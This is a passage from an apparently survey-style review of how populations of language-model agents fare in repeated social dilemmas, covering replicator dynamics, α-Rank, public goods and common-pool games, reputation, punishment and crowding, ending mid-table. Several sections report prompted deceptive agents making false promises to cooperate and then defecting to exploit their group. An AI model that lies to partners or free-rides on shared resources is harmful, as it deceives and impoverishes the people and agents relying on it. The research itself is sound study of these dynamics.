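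This lowers the population's average score. An all-neutral population averages 2.33 points a round, while an all-benevolent one averages 1.90, or 18% less. A player who switches from the neutral to the benevolent persona gains between 0.01 and 0.13 points a round, depending on the opponent. The switch lowers a neutral opponent's score by 0.49 points and a benevolent opponent's by 0.44. In this table, the choice between the two personas is therefore a social dilemma in which the benevolent persona is the selfish option.

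The name "benevolent" is misleading. The persona's prompt told agents to care about the opponent's payoff as much as their own, but also to defend their score against exploitation. Even with messages, benevolent agents intended to cooperate on only 33% of their moves. Their play most resembled Hard Tit for Tat, which punishes a single defection for several rounds. Since one move in ten was an accident, two such agents probably spent much of each game punishing each other for mistakes.

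After a round in which both players had defected, messages raised a neutral agent's chance of returning to cooperation from 9% to 22%. Deceptive agents used messages mainly to make false promises, and broke 84% of their promises to cooperate. The lies brought little profit in a two-player game, because the victim can stop cooperating with the liar. But in a four-player game in which agents can't withhold the benefits from one member of the group, a lone deceptive agent earned more than its companions.

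Resampling the payoff tables tests how often a corner remains stable when payoffs vary as much as expected with 15 games per pairing. The benevolent corner was stable in 70% of the resampled tables with messages, but in only 21% without them, and some tables had several stable corners. With messages, deceptive agents consistently died out. The 70% is not a predicted share of the population or the chance of winning from a given start.

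The most fragile number is the benevolent persona's 0.01 lead in an all-neutral population. If 2.33 and 2.34 were swapped, a few benevolent newcomers could not spread among neutral agents until they reached a 14% share. Even if the lead is real, benevolent agents need about 300 units of time under the replicator equation to grow from 1% to 50% of a neutral population. Deceptive agents that start as half of an otherwise benevolent population fall to 1% in about 18 units. The disappearance of deceptive agents is a much safer prediction than the replacement of neutral agents by benevolent ones, which might take longer than the model stays in use.

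### Agents that read each other's code

A population can have several possible winners even when agents can inspect one another. In an open-source game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's source code before choosing its moves. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had copies of Kimi-K2, an open-weight model, write such programs. After every ten rounds of play, each agent saw its opponent's code and rewrote its own. Each pairing went through ten of these cycles per run, for ten runs.

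Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested three designs, each defined by an instruction to the agent. The first told the agent to maximise its payoff, the second to do so without deceiving or exploiting its opponent, and the third to use deception where it helped. They measured the payoff each design earned against every design, including itself, then used the replicator equation to calculate how the mix would change from equal shares.

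In the Prisoner's Dilemma, an all-cooperative population and an all-deceptive population were both stable, so the starting mix decides which design survives. A population of plain payoff-maximisers was not stable. The researchers suggest that cooperative agents did well because rules like Tit for Tat are effective and easy to program.

The other game was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains a point for taking a coin of its own colour and loses two when its opponent takes a coin of that colour. The arrows all led to the payoff-maximisers, which eliminated both the cooperative and the deceptive agents. In both games, agents generally earned the most against cooperative opponents, so the payoff-maximisers in the Coin Game drove out the opponents that had earned them the most.

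Agents with the deceptive instruction attempted exploitation more often but didn't substantially outscore their opponents, so the results don't show that deception helps. These agents probably had little opportunity to hide anything, since opponents saw their programs. The diagrams come from a single model, and the researchers did not resample the payoffs as Tirapongprasert and colleagues did, so it is hard to tell how secure the two stable corners are.

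The programs also relied less on reading code than the set-up suggests. They used the opponent's code directly most often in the first cycle, then much less as agents came to rely on what they had learned between cycles. The payoffs in the table therefore come from agents that keep revising their programs, and a program frozen after its first version might have done worse. The section on copies that recognise one another covers how reading code can support cooperation.

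### Random imitation and α-Rank

The replicator equation describes a population so large that luck averages out. When three of 24 agents are copies of Tit for Tat, the equation predicts that Tit for Tat will take over, but its chance of doing so was only 37% under the random copying process in the previous section.

For small populations, an analyst can simulate each user's decisions. At each step, the program picks a random user, who has a small probability of trying a design at random, which modellers call mutation. Otherwise, the user compares their agent with another user's and may copy it. The analyst repeats this many times and records the mix. This works with any number of designs, any copying rule and payoffs that depend on whole groups, but it takes many runs, and the results can depend on copying and mutation rates that nobody has measured.

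A population that has settled on one of several possible winners stays there unless mutation keeps introducing other designs, some of which will eventually take over. In the worked case, a single Tit for Tat agent takes over a population of defectors far more often than a single defector takes over a population of Tit for Tat agents. In the long run, the population therefore spends nearly all its time playing Tit for Tat, wherever it started. This may not help a company choosing a design for next month, because the mix by then may still depend on where it started.

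In *α-Rank*, Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019) turned this idea into a ranking method. They wanted to compare many game-playing programs, but diagrams of the replicator equation become impractical beyond three or four. α-Rank assumes that mutations are so rare that each new design either takes over or dies out before the next one appears, so the population nearly always consists of a single design. The method calculates the chance that one copy of each design would take over a population of each other design. It uses these chances to work out how much time the population spends with each design, and ranks the designs by that time, longest first.

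The α in the name measures how strongly users respond to payoffs. A user copies an agent that leads by *D* points with a probability of

1 / (1 + *e*^(−*αD*))

If α is zero, users copy at random and all designs have equal shares. As α rises, the shares of designs that lose out in the long run drop toward zero. *α-Rank-Collections* (2022) describes the usual practice of using the largest α for which a computer can still calculate a result.

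α-Rank handles cycles well. In rock-paper-scissors, it gives each design a third of the time, where an ordinary league table might put one of them first because of which opponents entered. A third of the time doesn't mean a third of the agents, however, because the model has everyone playing Rock, then everyone playing Paper, and so on. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) uses α-Rank for this reason. It compares 16 algorithms, one of them evolved with a language model, across many games. For each two-player game, this takes 136 pairings with at least 100 games each.

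The method's predictions can be badly wrong in social dilemmas. For a single population, Omidshafiei and colleagues compare what two designs earn against each other and ignore what copies of the same design earn among themselves. This omission doesn't matter in Go, because one player's win is the other's loss and a design can only break even against itself. But in the worked case, the method compares the defector's 14 points with Tit for Tat's 9. With 24 agents and α at 0.1, it therefore predicts that the population spends about 100,000 times as long defecting as playing Tit for Tat. When the same copying rule uses each agent's average over all 23 of its matches, it favours Tit for Tat by about nine million to one.

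α-Rank also has no way to represent coexistence. Given Maynard Smith and Price's payoffs, it would put Hawk far ahead of Mouse, because a Hawk earns much more when the two meet. An analyst would not learn that the two coexist.

The replicator equation is the best choice for a few designs in a large population, because its diagram shows the basins and any coexistence. Simulation is better for a few dozen agents, or when the analyst knows how users switch between designs. α-Rank is useful for ranking a long list of designs in games with winners and losers. It also suits games with separate roles, such as buyer and seller, because it can treat each role as its own population, so that copies within a role never meet.

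### Twenty-four agents over five phases

Payne and Alloui-Cros let populations evolve by a fixed rule instead of calculating where they would settle. Each of the twelve designs started with two copies. The table shows which designs had gained copies and which had disappeared by the fifth phase. The percentages are the chance of a match ending after each round.

| Tournament | Copies of the designs that grew | Designs that disappeared |
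|---|---|---|
| Older models, 10% | Pavlov 6, Grim Trigger 5, Bayesian 3 | Alternator, Prober, Random, Suspicious Tit for Tat |
| Older models, 25% | Tit for Tat 3 | None |
| Newer models, 10% | Bayesian 7, OpenAI 3 | Alternator, Random |
| Newer models, 25% | None | None |
| Newer models, 75% | Gemini 16, Suspicious Tit for Tat 8 | The other ten |
| Newer models, 10%, one Random agent put back each phase | Bayesian 4, Generous Tit for Tat 4, Gemini 3, Gradual 3, Pavlov 3 | Alternator, Prober, Suspicious Tit for Tat |

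Grim Trigger cooperates until its opponent defects once, then defects for the rest of the match. The Bayesian agent estimates which of four simple strategies its opponent is playing and chooses the best reply. Suspicious Tit for Tat plays Tit for Tat but defects on the first move.

In a seventh tournament, with a 10% chance of ending, the 20 agents started as four copies each of Bayesian, Random, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's model. Bayesian and Gemini finished with six copies each, Claude with five and OpenAI's model with three.

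The researchers call the 25% setting an "equilibrium sweet spot" because the mix of designs never changed in the newer models' tournament. Rounding in the update rule could also explain this. After each phase, the rule divides a design's score per move by the average over all designs, squares the result, multiplies it by the design's number of copies and rounds to a whole number. A design with two copies therefore stays at two unless it scores at least about 12% above the average or 13% below it.

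A design with two copies that scores 10% above average in every phase never grows, because each update gives it 2 × 1.1² = 2.42 copies, which rounds back to two. Without rounding, and before any adjustment to the total, it would have more than four copies after four updates. The population may therefore have looked stable while some designs were doing clearly better than others.

Rounding also favours designs that are already common. A design with seven copies gains an eighth copy from a 4% lead, while a design with two copies gains none from a 10% lead. The rule therefore adds positive frequency dependence that does not come from the game. Squaring is less of a problem because it speeds up change without altering which of two designs gains on the other.

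A further step keeps the total at 24 agents. If rounding leaves too many, the rule removes agents from the lowest-scoring design until that design has none left, then from the next lowest. If rounding leaves too few, the rule adds all the missing agents to the highest-scoring design, however small its lead.

This step probably explains the most dramatic change in the 75% tournament, when five designs, four of them with two copies each, vanished between the third and fourth phases. A two-copy design disappears because of its own score only if it earns less than half the average. Expected payoffs, assuming that Gemini always defected and that Bayesian played like Grim Trigger, would have left each of the five with one or two copies after rounding. But the total across all designs would then have been 33. Cutting it to 24 removes all five and leaves 15 copies of Gemini and nine of Suspicious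 Tit for Tat, close to the actual 17 and seven.

Defecting first is an advantage in such short matches, and both survivors did it, so Gemini's success was still not an artifact of the rule. But once only these two remained, they defected against each other and scored almost the same. The final two-to-one split is therefore weak evidence that Gemini is better than Suspicious Tit for Tat, a one-line program.

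Each tournament was run only once, so the results that recur across tournaments are the most convincing. Bayesian gained copies and Random lost them in all four tournaments with a 10% chance of ending, each of which had a different set of opponents. Five phases are too few to show where a population settles. In Axelrod's simulation, the program Harrington grew for 200 generations before it collapsed, so it would have looked like a lasting success in a tournament this short.

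### Why a forecast may fail

All of these methods assume that the designs stay the same while their shares change. In Payne and Alloui-Cros's tournaments with a 10% chance of ending, Pavlov finished with six copies and Grim Trigger with five when they played against older language models. With newer models, each finished with two. Only four of the 24 starting agents differed between these tournaments. Payne and Alloui-Cros attribute much of the change to Gemini, whose cooperation rate rose from 63% to 85%. Each tournament was run only once, so the difference could be due to luck, but their explanation is plausible because an update to one design changes the payoffs of all the designs that meet it.

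A forecast can also fail when a new design appears, because one made for three designs contains no information about a fourth. At the junction, "never give way" and "always give way" coexist until someone introduces a rule that uses direction to decide who gives way. An analyst can test whether a forecast still holds after adding the new designs that seem most likely, such as a cheaper version of the incumbent or one that exploits its known weaknesses. The slower the predicted change, the more likely a new design will arrive before the change is complete.

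Even with a fixed set of designs, their shares can move chaotically. Omidshafiei and colleagues note that this can happen in some simple two-player games with three or more strategies on each side. When it does, a tiny error in the starting mix grows until the forecast is useless.

Language models may also play differently when only the size of the payoffs changes. Han and colleagues had five models play ten-round Prisoner's Dilemmas against copies of themselves, in 10,000 games and five languages. They multiplied the payoffs by ten factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Scaling the payoffs doesn't change which move is better, so a player that only maximizes its payoff should behave the same way at every scale.

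Han and colleagues compared the results with a model of random imitation among four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, Tit for Tat and Pavlov. Stakes do matter in that model, because users respond more strongly to larger differences. Always-defect was more common at the highest stakes than at the lowest in all 80 combinations of settings they tried.

Taken together, the five language models moved in the opposite direction and defected less as the stakes rose, but the average doesn't describe any of them well. Most of the drop came from Grok 4.20 and GPT-5.4 Nano. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%, with the lowest rates at tiny stakes, and GPT-5.4 Nano's rose from about 44% and then levelled off. Qwen3 cooperated slightly less as the stakes rose, and Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation dipped and then recovered.

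Han and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment doesn't refute evolutionary theory. Their imitation model predicts which rules spread when users copy successful ones, but nobody copied anything in the experiment. The language models may have reacted to unfamiliar decimals, or to parts of the prompt that stayed the same as the payoffs changed. The largest shifts occurred at or below the original stakes, which is consistent with small fractions confusing the models.

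The result undermines the payoff table used for forecasting. At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative. Claude and Gemini reversed this at larger scales, so the ranking of two prompts could also reverse. Project Deal's agents haggled over items with a median price of $12, so multiplying their gains by a thousand wouldn't give a reliable payoff table for agents that negotiate the price of a car.

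## Groups that share a resource

Suppose thousands of AI assistants use one online service, which slows down when it gets too many requests. An assistant that sends requests constantly gets more done for its user, but everyone shares the delay it causes. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives this example and also cites a real case, in which programs gathering training data for language models knocked small code-hosting sites offline.

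A table of pairwise results is a poor guide to how assistants will fare on such a service, because the harm that one assistant does to another depends on how many others are using the service. Reciprocity also works less well, because retaliation affects every user. Tit for Tat can punish a defector by defecting against that agent alone, but an assistant that responds to another's overuse by flooding the service slows it down for everyone. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) studies groups of three because they are the smallest groups in which effects beyond those between pairs can arise.

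### Three games for groups

Willis and colleagues used three games. In each, *n* agents choose between cooperating and defecting in every round, and *j* of them cooperate.

In the public goods game, each agent has 1 point and either keeps it or pays it into a common fund. The fund multiplies what it receives by *k* and splits the result equally. An agent's payoff is

*kj*/*n*, plus 1 if it kept its point

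With *k* set to 2, each agent gets 2 points if all contribute and 1 if none do. A contributor gives up 1 point and gets back 2/*n* points from its own contribution, so an agent gains 1 − 2/*n* points a round by free-riding, whatever the others do. The gain is 0.5 points in a group of 4 and about 0.97 in a group of 64.

In the collective risk game, the group suffers a disaster unless at least *m* agents contribute. An agent's payoff is

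*k* if *j* is at least *m*, plus 1 if it kept its point

Here *k* is again 2 and *m* is half the group. In a group of 4, one contribution achieves nothing, a second earns every member 2 points, and a third or fourth is wasted. Welfare is therefore highest when exactly half the agents contribute.

In the common pool game, agents harvest from a stock that regrows, such as a forest. If the stock is *S*, an agent's payoff is

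*S*/(2*n*) if it harvests with restraint, or *S*/*n* if it harvests intensively

If *R* is what remains after the harvest and *K* is the most the forest can hold, the next round's stock is *R* + 2*R*(1 − *R*/*K*), up to a maximum of *K*. When everyone shows restraint, half of a full stock remains, and the forest regrows completely. When everyone harvests intensively, nothing remains and the stock never recovers.

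Group size also affects how much an agent gains by harvesting intensively. With *K* set to 4*n*, an agent earns 40 points over 20 rounds if everyone shows restraint. If one agent always harvests intensively while the others hold back, it earns about 46 in a group of 4 and about 79 in a group of 64. Its harvesting cuts the small group's stock to less than half by the last round but hardly changes the large group's stock.

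In the public goods game, an agent's payoff is the sum of its payoffs from pairwise interactions if every agent either always contributes or never does. This no longer holds when agents react to the total number of contributors, and it never holds in the other two games.

### Nine thousand strategies

Willis and colleagues asked small models from three companies, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, to describe a strategy in words and then turn it into a program. Cooperative prompts asked for an altruistic, benevolent, collective or prosocial strategy, and selfish prompts asked for an individualistic, opportunistic, self-interested or selfish one. They collected 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, 9,216 in total. The programs played for 20 rounds and could see how many agents had cooperated, but not which ones.

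The cooperative programs from different models varied in how readily they cooperated. The researchers tested each program against every possible sequence of moves by three opponents over seven rounds. In the public goods game, the cooperative programs from Claude and GPT contributed about two thirds of the time, while Gemini's contributed only 39% of the time. Gemini's typical cooperative program kept contributing only if all three opponents had contributed, while for the other two models roughly one contributing opponent was enough. Selfish programs contributed between 8% and 14% of the time.

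The researchers then filled groups of 4 to 256 with cooperative and selfish programs from the same model. They measured welfare on a scale from the lowest total the group could earn (0%) to the highest (100%).

| Game | Claude | Gemini | GPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Collapses when about 60% are selfish | Stays good even when all are selfish | Collapses when about 60% are selfish, and nears 0% |
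| Collective risk | High until about 60% are selfish | High until about 50% are selfish | High until about 55% are selfish |
| Common pool | High if all are cooperative; falls as selfish agents increase, especially in large groups | Good in any mix in groups of 4; at most 50% in groups of 64 | Much the same as Claude |

In the collective risk game, replacing some cooperative agents with selfish ones initially raises welfare, because an all-cooperative group contributes more than it needs to. Gemini does well in the public goods game mainly because many of its selfish programs contribute in the first round, which the other models' selfish programs rarely do.

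### Which designs users end up copying

A model that keeps welfare high won't necessarily spread. To find out which designs would, Willis and colleagues simulated 512 users, each running one of six designs. A design is a model paired with an attitude. In each generation, every agent played four games in randomly formed groups. Each user then compared payoffs with one other user and was more likely to copy that user's design if it had earned more. Users who switched drew a new program from the 512 written for that design, since people can rarely see the code that someone else's assistant runs. A user's model also had a 0.25% chance of changing at random, as did the attitude.

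The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations, in 100 runs.

| Game | Group size | Share of selfish designs | Most common design | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 60% | Selfish Gemini (27%) | 65% |
| Public goods | 64 | 89% | Selfish GPT (65%) | 4% |
| Collective risk | 4 | 82% | Selfish GPT (38%) | 57% |
| Collective risk | 64 | 91% | Selfish GPT (80%) | 23% |
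| Common pool | 4 | 44% | Cooperative Gemini (43%) | 91% |
| Common pool | 64 | 81% | Selfish Claude (38%) | 15% |

In groups of 64, selfish designs dominate every game. Welfare in the public goods game is 4%, which means that agents average 1.04 points a round when they could have averaged 2. Welfare in the collective risk game is 23%, slightly less than the 24% a group would score if nobody contributed. A group with no contributors scores above 0% because 0% stands for a worse outcome, in which 31 of the 64 agents contribute and just miss the threshold.

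Group size also affects which company's model spreads. In the common pool game, Gemini's two designs together hold 84% of the population in groups of 4 and 19% in groups of 64. A developer who tested only small groups would wrongly expect Gemini to win in large ones.

### How small groups can protect cooperative designs

Willis and colleagues suggest that small groups help cooperative designs through group selection. Some small groups will consist entirely of cooperative agents by chance. If those groups earn much more than the rest, cooperative designs can remain competitive even though selfish agents do better in mixed groups.

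Consider two designs that play the public goods game in groups of 4 for 20 rounds. A cautious agent contributes in the first round, and afterwards only if all three others contributed in the round before. A selfish agent never contributes. If each design has half the population, an agent can expect these totals:

| Cautious agents among the other three | Chance | A cautious agent earns | A selfish agent earns |
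|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/8 | 19.5 | 20 |
| 1 | 3/8 | 20 | 20.5 |
| 2 | 3/8 | 20.5 | 21 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 40 | 21.5 |
| Average | | 22.6 | 20.8 |

A single selfish agent ends contributions after the first round, so a cautious agent loses very little in a mixed group. In an all-cautious group, everyone earns 2 points every round. Only one case in eight is an all-cautious group, but the gain there outweighs the small losses in the other seven.

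The cautious design earns more than the selfish one when its share is above 30%. In groups of 64, the same rule requires all 63 others to be cautious, which raises the threshold to 95%.

Small groups wouldn't protect agents that contributed unconditionally. Because groups form at random, both designs would play with the same mix of agents on average, and the contributors would earn 10 points less per game whatever their share of the population. Cooperative agents need to stop contributing when others free-ride, as most of the typical programs did.

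In the collective risk game, being in an all-cooperative group brings no such reward. Each member gets 2 points a round, the same as a contributor in a group of two contributors and two free-riders, where the free-riders get 3. An agent gains by contributing only if its contribution brings the group up to the threshold, which in a group of 4 requires exactly one of the others to contribute. In groups of 4, the gap between contributors and free-riders is smallest when one agent in three always contributes, and even then contributors average 0.11 points a round less. In groups of 64, the gap is at least 0.8 points. Cooperative programs were easy to exploit because they contributed even when the group already had enough contributors. GPT's cooperative programs contributed 91% of the time, averaged over every possible sequence of opponents' moves in the seven-round tests.

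### How firm the results are

The simulations only partly support the group-selection explanation. If payoffs had no influence on copying, half the users would run a cooperative design on average. In the public goods game with groups of 4, only 40% of users ran one, so selfish designs still had an advantage, though a smaller one than in groups of 64.

The copying rule also left a lot to chance. A user with the lowest possible payoff who met one with the highest possible payoff would copy that user's design only 73% of the time. Willis and colleagues repeated the simulations with users who responded a quarter as strongly to payoffs, and with users who responded four times as strongly. These are the results for groups of 4:

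| Game | Cooperative share with weak, standard and strong responses | Welfare with weak, standard and strong responses |
|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 53%, 40%, 18% | 71%, 65%, 49% |
| Collective risk | 26%, 18%, 24% | 67%, 57%, 56% |
| Common pool | 61%, 56%, 12% | 83%, 91%, 94% |

With strong responses, cooperative designs nearly disappear from the common pool game, but welfare is at its highest. Selfish Gemini makes up 87% of the population, and its programs preserve the stock well in small groups. Small groups therefore protect welfare in this game more reliably than they protect cooperative designs.

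In groups of 64, selfish designs held a share of between 64% and 97% at every setting, and welfare never rose above 26%. When agents played 16 games per generation instead of four, the results changed very little at either group size. This suggests that cooperative designs did not survive through lucky runs of good groups, because the extra games should have averaged out that luck and reduced their share.

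Willis and colleagues say their setup is greatly simplified. Agents have only two actions, can't communicate, and keep the same program for a whole game, although the program can react to what happens. Users have no brand loyalty and pay nothing to switch, so real populations may change more slowly. The researchers therefore treat the results as a sign of risk, not a forecast.

Anonymity may be the most important simplification. Agents that can't tell who defected can't avoid, fine or refuse to pay the defector. Experiments that let agents identify one another have produced much more cooperation in some cases and none in others. Most used groups of 3 to 20, so they don't show what would happen in a group of 64.

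### Reputation and contracts

Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, offered 20 agents a voluntary energy-saving scheme that would benefit everyone but inconvenience those who joined. The agents, which ran on the older GPT-4o mini, rated one another after each conversation, passed on gossip and decided whom to stay in contact with. By the end, 85% were taking part, compared with 19% when agents had neither ratings nor gossip. Participation was 81% with ratings alone and 29% with gossip alone. The researchers didn't measure payoffs in this scheme, so the result doesn't show whether people would copy the agents that stayed out.

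Reputation helped much less in *CoopEval*, which compares several remedies across four social dilemmas. It tells every model to maximise its own points and averages their payoffs on a scale from 0% (the payoff if everyone defects) to 100% (the payoff if everyone cooperates). It then uses the replicator equation to calculate what the payoffs would be after people had switched to more successful models.

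| Remedy | Payoffs with equal shares of six models | Payoffs after selection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, showing a partner's recent history | 32% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, also showing the history of its past partners | 23% | Not calculated |
| Repeated play with the same partners | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Under mediation, agents can let a third party choose for them by a published rule, such as contributing only if everyone has delegated. Under contracts, agents agree in advance on payments that depend on what each agent does. In the public goods game with a multiplier of 2, a contract could make every free-rider pay the other members a total of 1 point a round. This would remove the incentive to free-ride in a group of any size, because the gain from free-riding is always less than 1 point.

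Selection raises welfare under repetition, mediation and contracts because agents then earn more by cooperating. Without a remedy, it lowers welfare, as it did in Willis and colleagues' large groups. But only one of the four dilemmas, a three-player public goods game, has more than two players, so the high figures may not carry over to large groups. Repetition in particular should work less well there, because an agent can't punish one free-rider without hurting the rest of the group.

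The effect of reputation may differ between the two experiments because Ren and colleagues' agents could drop partners they distrusted, while *CoopEval* assigns partners at random. *CoopEval*'s agents also cooperated less with partners that had just cooperated than with partners that had no history, although reputation is meant to reward cooperation.

### Punishment

In public goods experiments with people, contributions rise sharply when players can pay to fine one another. Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, repeated such an experiment with groups of four agents running Qwen 2.5, an older family of open-weight models. Each agent had 20 tokens a round and could spend 1 token to take 3 from another member. In the human experiments, punishment raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens. Among the agents, it lowered them by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens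 at all six model sizes.

Poor targeting partly explains this. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. The largest model did punish low contributors more, but contributions still didn't rise.

In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents chose each round between a group that allowed fines and rewards and one that didn't. Llama 3.3 contributed an average of 18.7 of its 20 tokens, about as much as people in a similar experiment. It achieved this almost entirely with rewards, whereas people punished more often than they rewarded. The early reasoning model o1-mini contributed only 5.4 tokens, and 69% of its agents were free-riders. The gap between reasoning models and others may have closed since then, because newer models of both kinds nearly always defect in *CoopEval* when there is no mechanism to encourage cooperation.

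Punishment creates a further dilemma, which Piedrahita and colleagues describe. Everyone benefits when free-riders start contributing, but only the agents that punish them give up earnings to make that happen. A design that contributes but leaves the punishing to others therefore earns more than one that contributes and punishes. If users copy the higher earner, punishment will become rarer until free-riding is profitable again.

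The size of the fine also matters. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), where strategies could spread through a population, defectors took over by the second iteration when the model chose the penalties itself, while high fixed penalties led agents to cooperate. Agents may not propose fining each other at all. In the 30 runs that *Internal vs. External* (2026) reports, agents who discussed what rules to adopt never proposed that members pay to punish one another, and preferred penalties that an overseer would administer.

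### Messages and binding rules

Messages can help the wrong design. In Tirapongprasert and colleagues' game for four, agents either harvest apples or clean up the waste that stops apples from growing. These are the average payoffs per round when one deceptive agent joins three others:

| Group | Deceptive agent, without messages | Each of the others, without messages | Deceptive agent, with messages | Each of the others, with messages |
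|---|---|---|---|---|
| With three benevolent agents | 3.76 | 2.14 | 7.13 | 1.38 |
| With three neutral agents | 3.92 | 2.03 | 7.87 | 1.21 |

In 43% of the cases when the deceptive agent harvested, it had promised to clean. The others cleaned more often when messages were allowed, so more apples grew, and the deceptive agent took most of them. In groups that mixed only benevolent and neutral agents, the average payoff with messages was about 2.1. A newly introduced deceptive design would therefore spread quickly if people copied whichever design earned most.

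The deceptive persona died out in the two-player Prisoner's Dilemma, but in this game the other agents can't stop cleaning without losing their own apples. Deceptive agents do worse as they become more common, earning 3.32 each when three of them share a group with one benevolent agent. But the benevolent agent earns only 0.79, so its design couldn't spread from that mix.

Binding rules avoid this problem because they apply to liars too. In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let five agents share a fishery and vote on laws, written as code, that could limit catches, move savings between agents or expel a member. He extended GovSim, an earlier simulation in which only a small fraction of models preserved the shared resource (*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, 2026).

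When there were enough fish for everyone, the group survived without anyone starving in 75% of runs with laws and 52.5% of runs without them. The difference was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, laws raised survival only from zero to 2.5%.

The agents often proposed expelling someone, but laws whose preview named the member to be expelled passed only 1.6% of the time. In a separate test, Rehm took one such law and varied only the timing of the expulsion. Voters approved it 8% of the time if it named someone to expel immediately, and 55% of the time if the expulsion would happen in some later crisis. Starting the group with 100 units of savings raised survival to 27.5%, mostly because the agents could then share the savings and keep all five members.

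## Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one design tend to respond similarly to the same situation, so a choice that works for one copy can fail when many copies make it. Traders call this crowding. It can happen without free-riding, and even when all the agents have the same goal.

### One hundred agents and two servers

Suppose 100 agents each send a request to one of two servers. The fallback server gives each agent that uses it 0.5 points. The fast server can handle 30 requests, worth 1 point each, and if more than 30 agents choose it, they share the 30 points equally. Agents of one design always pick the fast server, and all other agents use the fallback.

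| Copies of the fast design | Payoff of each copy | Payoff of each other agent | Total for all 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.5 | 55 |
| 30 | 1 | 0.5 | 65 |
| 45 | 0.67 | 0.5 | 57.5 |
| 60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50 |
| 100 | 0.3 | – | 30 |

The 31st user to adopt the fast design gains 0.47 points, but because the fast server is already full, the total falls by half a point. Users still gain by switching until 60 copies are running, when the design no longer has an advantage and the total has fallen from 65 to 50. The agents could have earned the same total without a fast server.

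Competition between users causes that loss, but agents with a common goal can fail too. Suppose one firm runs all 100 agents and tells each to do what is best for the group. Every copy can work out that 30 agents should use the fast server, but none can tell whether it should be one of them. If they all choose the same server, the total is 30 or 50 points. If each copy instead picks the fast server with 30% probability, the total averages about 63.

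### El Farol and the minority game

The economist Brian Arthur described a similar problem in 1994 and named it after El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. In the version that *Shedding light on El Farol* analyses, 100 people decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. If they all forecast a quiet night, they all go and the bar is packed. *The Minority Game*, an introductory guide, explains that reasoning alone can't solve the problem because past attendance fits many different forecasts and nobody knows which ones the others are using.

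The minority game is a simpler version in which an odd number of players each pick one of two sides and those on the smaller side win. The pilot with rare and common Gemini agents in *Crowded at the Frontier* used this game with 11 players. Winners gained a point and losers lost one.

| Copies of the stronger model (of 11) | Its lead over the weaker model, per round |
|---|---|
| 1 | +0.11 |
| 2 | −0.02 |
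| 3 | −0.04 |
| 6 | −0.33 |

The paper explains the reversal with a simple model. Suppose that the weaker agents lean toward one side, choosing it with probability ½ + *ε*, and that each stronger agent picks the opposite side with probability *q*. The stronger agents win until there are enough of them to turn their side into the majority, which happens when their share reaches

2*ε* / (2*ε* + 2*q* − 1)

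The researchers estimated *ε* at 0.039 and *q* at 0.737, which puts the tipping point at 14%, or about one and a half agents out of 11. A higher *q* lowers the tipping point, so when a model detects the crowd's habits more reliably, its copies start crowding each other at a smaller share of the agents.

When all 11 agents ran the stronger model, each lost 0.40 points a round, compared with about 0.25 for players who choose by coin flip. But the pilot had only one to three runs per mix, and the stronger agents may not have been predicting the others' choices, since six agents following any shared rule would make up a majority of the 11.

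In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026), groups of three or four agents decided each round whether to draw on a resource that could supply only one or two of them. Groups of larger models exceeded the capacity 72.5% of the time, and groups of smaller models 53.8%. Agents that requested at random, just often enough to match the capacity on average, would have exceeded it about 26% to 31% of the time.

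That benchmark suits an operator who wants to avoid overloads, but the scoring rewarded agents for requesting more often than that. Independent agents that cared only about their own scores would overload the resource 50% of the time with three agents and one unit, and 57% of the time with four agents and two units. Only the larger models clearly exceeded those rates, though Mori and Johnson acknowledge that they didn't fully control the comparison between model sizes.

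### Idle servers and empty roads

The clearest evidence comes from an experiment much like the worked example. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave each of 16 agents one job to finish within four rounds. In one version, server A could process six jobs a round and server B could process two.

When agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received, all 12 groups behaved identically. All 16 agents in each group chose server A, the ten that A rejected switched to server B, and the eight that B rejected went back to A. When agents couldn't see the request counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the jobs finished sooner.

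In another version, server A had broken down and recovered. In each of 24 groups, nine agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 still had jobs to finish in the last round, and all of them saw a record of a successful request to A. All nine chose A in every group, so A processed six jobs and server B processed none, although together they could have processed eight. An agent that expected the others to choose A had a two-in-three chance of succeeding there and was certain to succeed at B, so selfishness doesn't explain the result. All five models that Ezaki and colleagues tested left some capacity unused after seeing such a record.

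People may be better than AI agents at avoiding the same choice. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) describes a game in which commuters choose between two identical roads. The average journey takes 60 units of time if they split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road. A warning about other drivers made the agents more likely to choose the same road, so traffic stayed uneven, while people who received the warning took the emptier road.

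### When acting alike helps

The same similarity is useful when agents need to agree. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked people and 16 language models open questions, such as naming a city, and measured how often two independent answers matched.

| What earned a reward | Two copies of a model agreed | Two people agreed |
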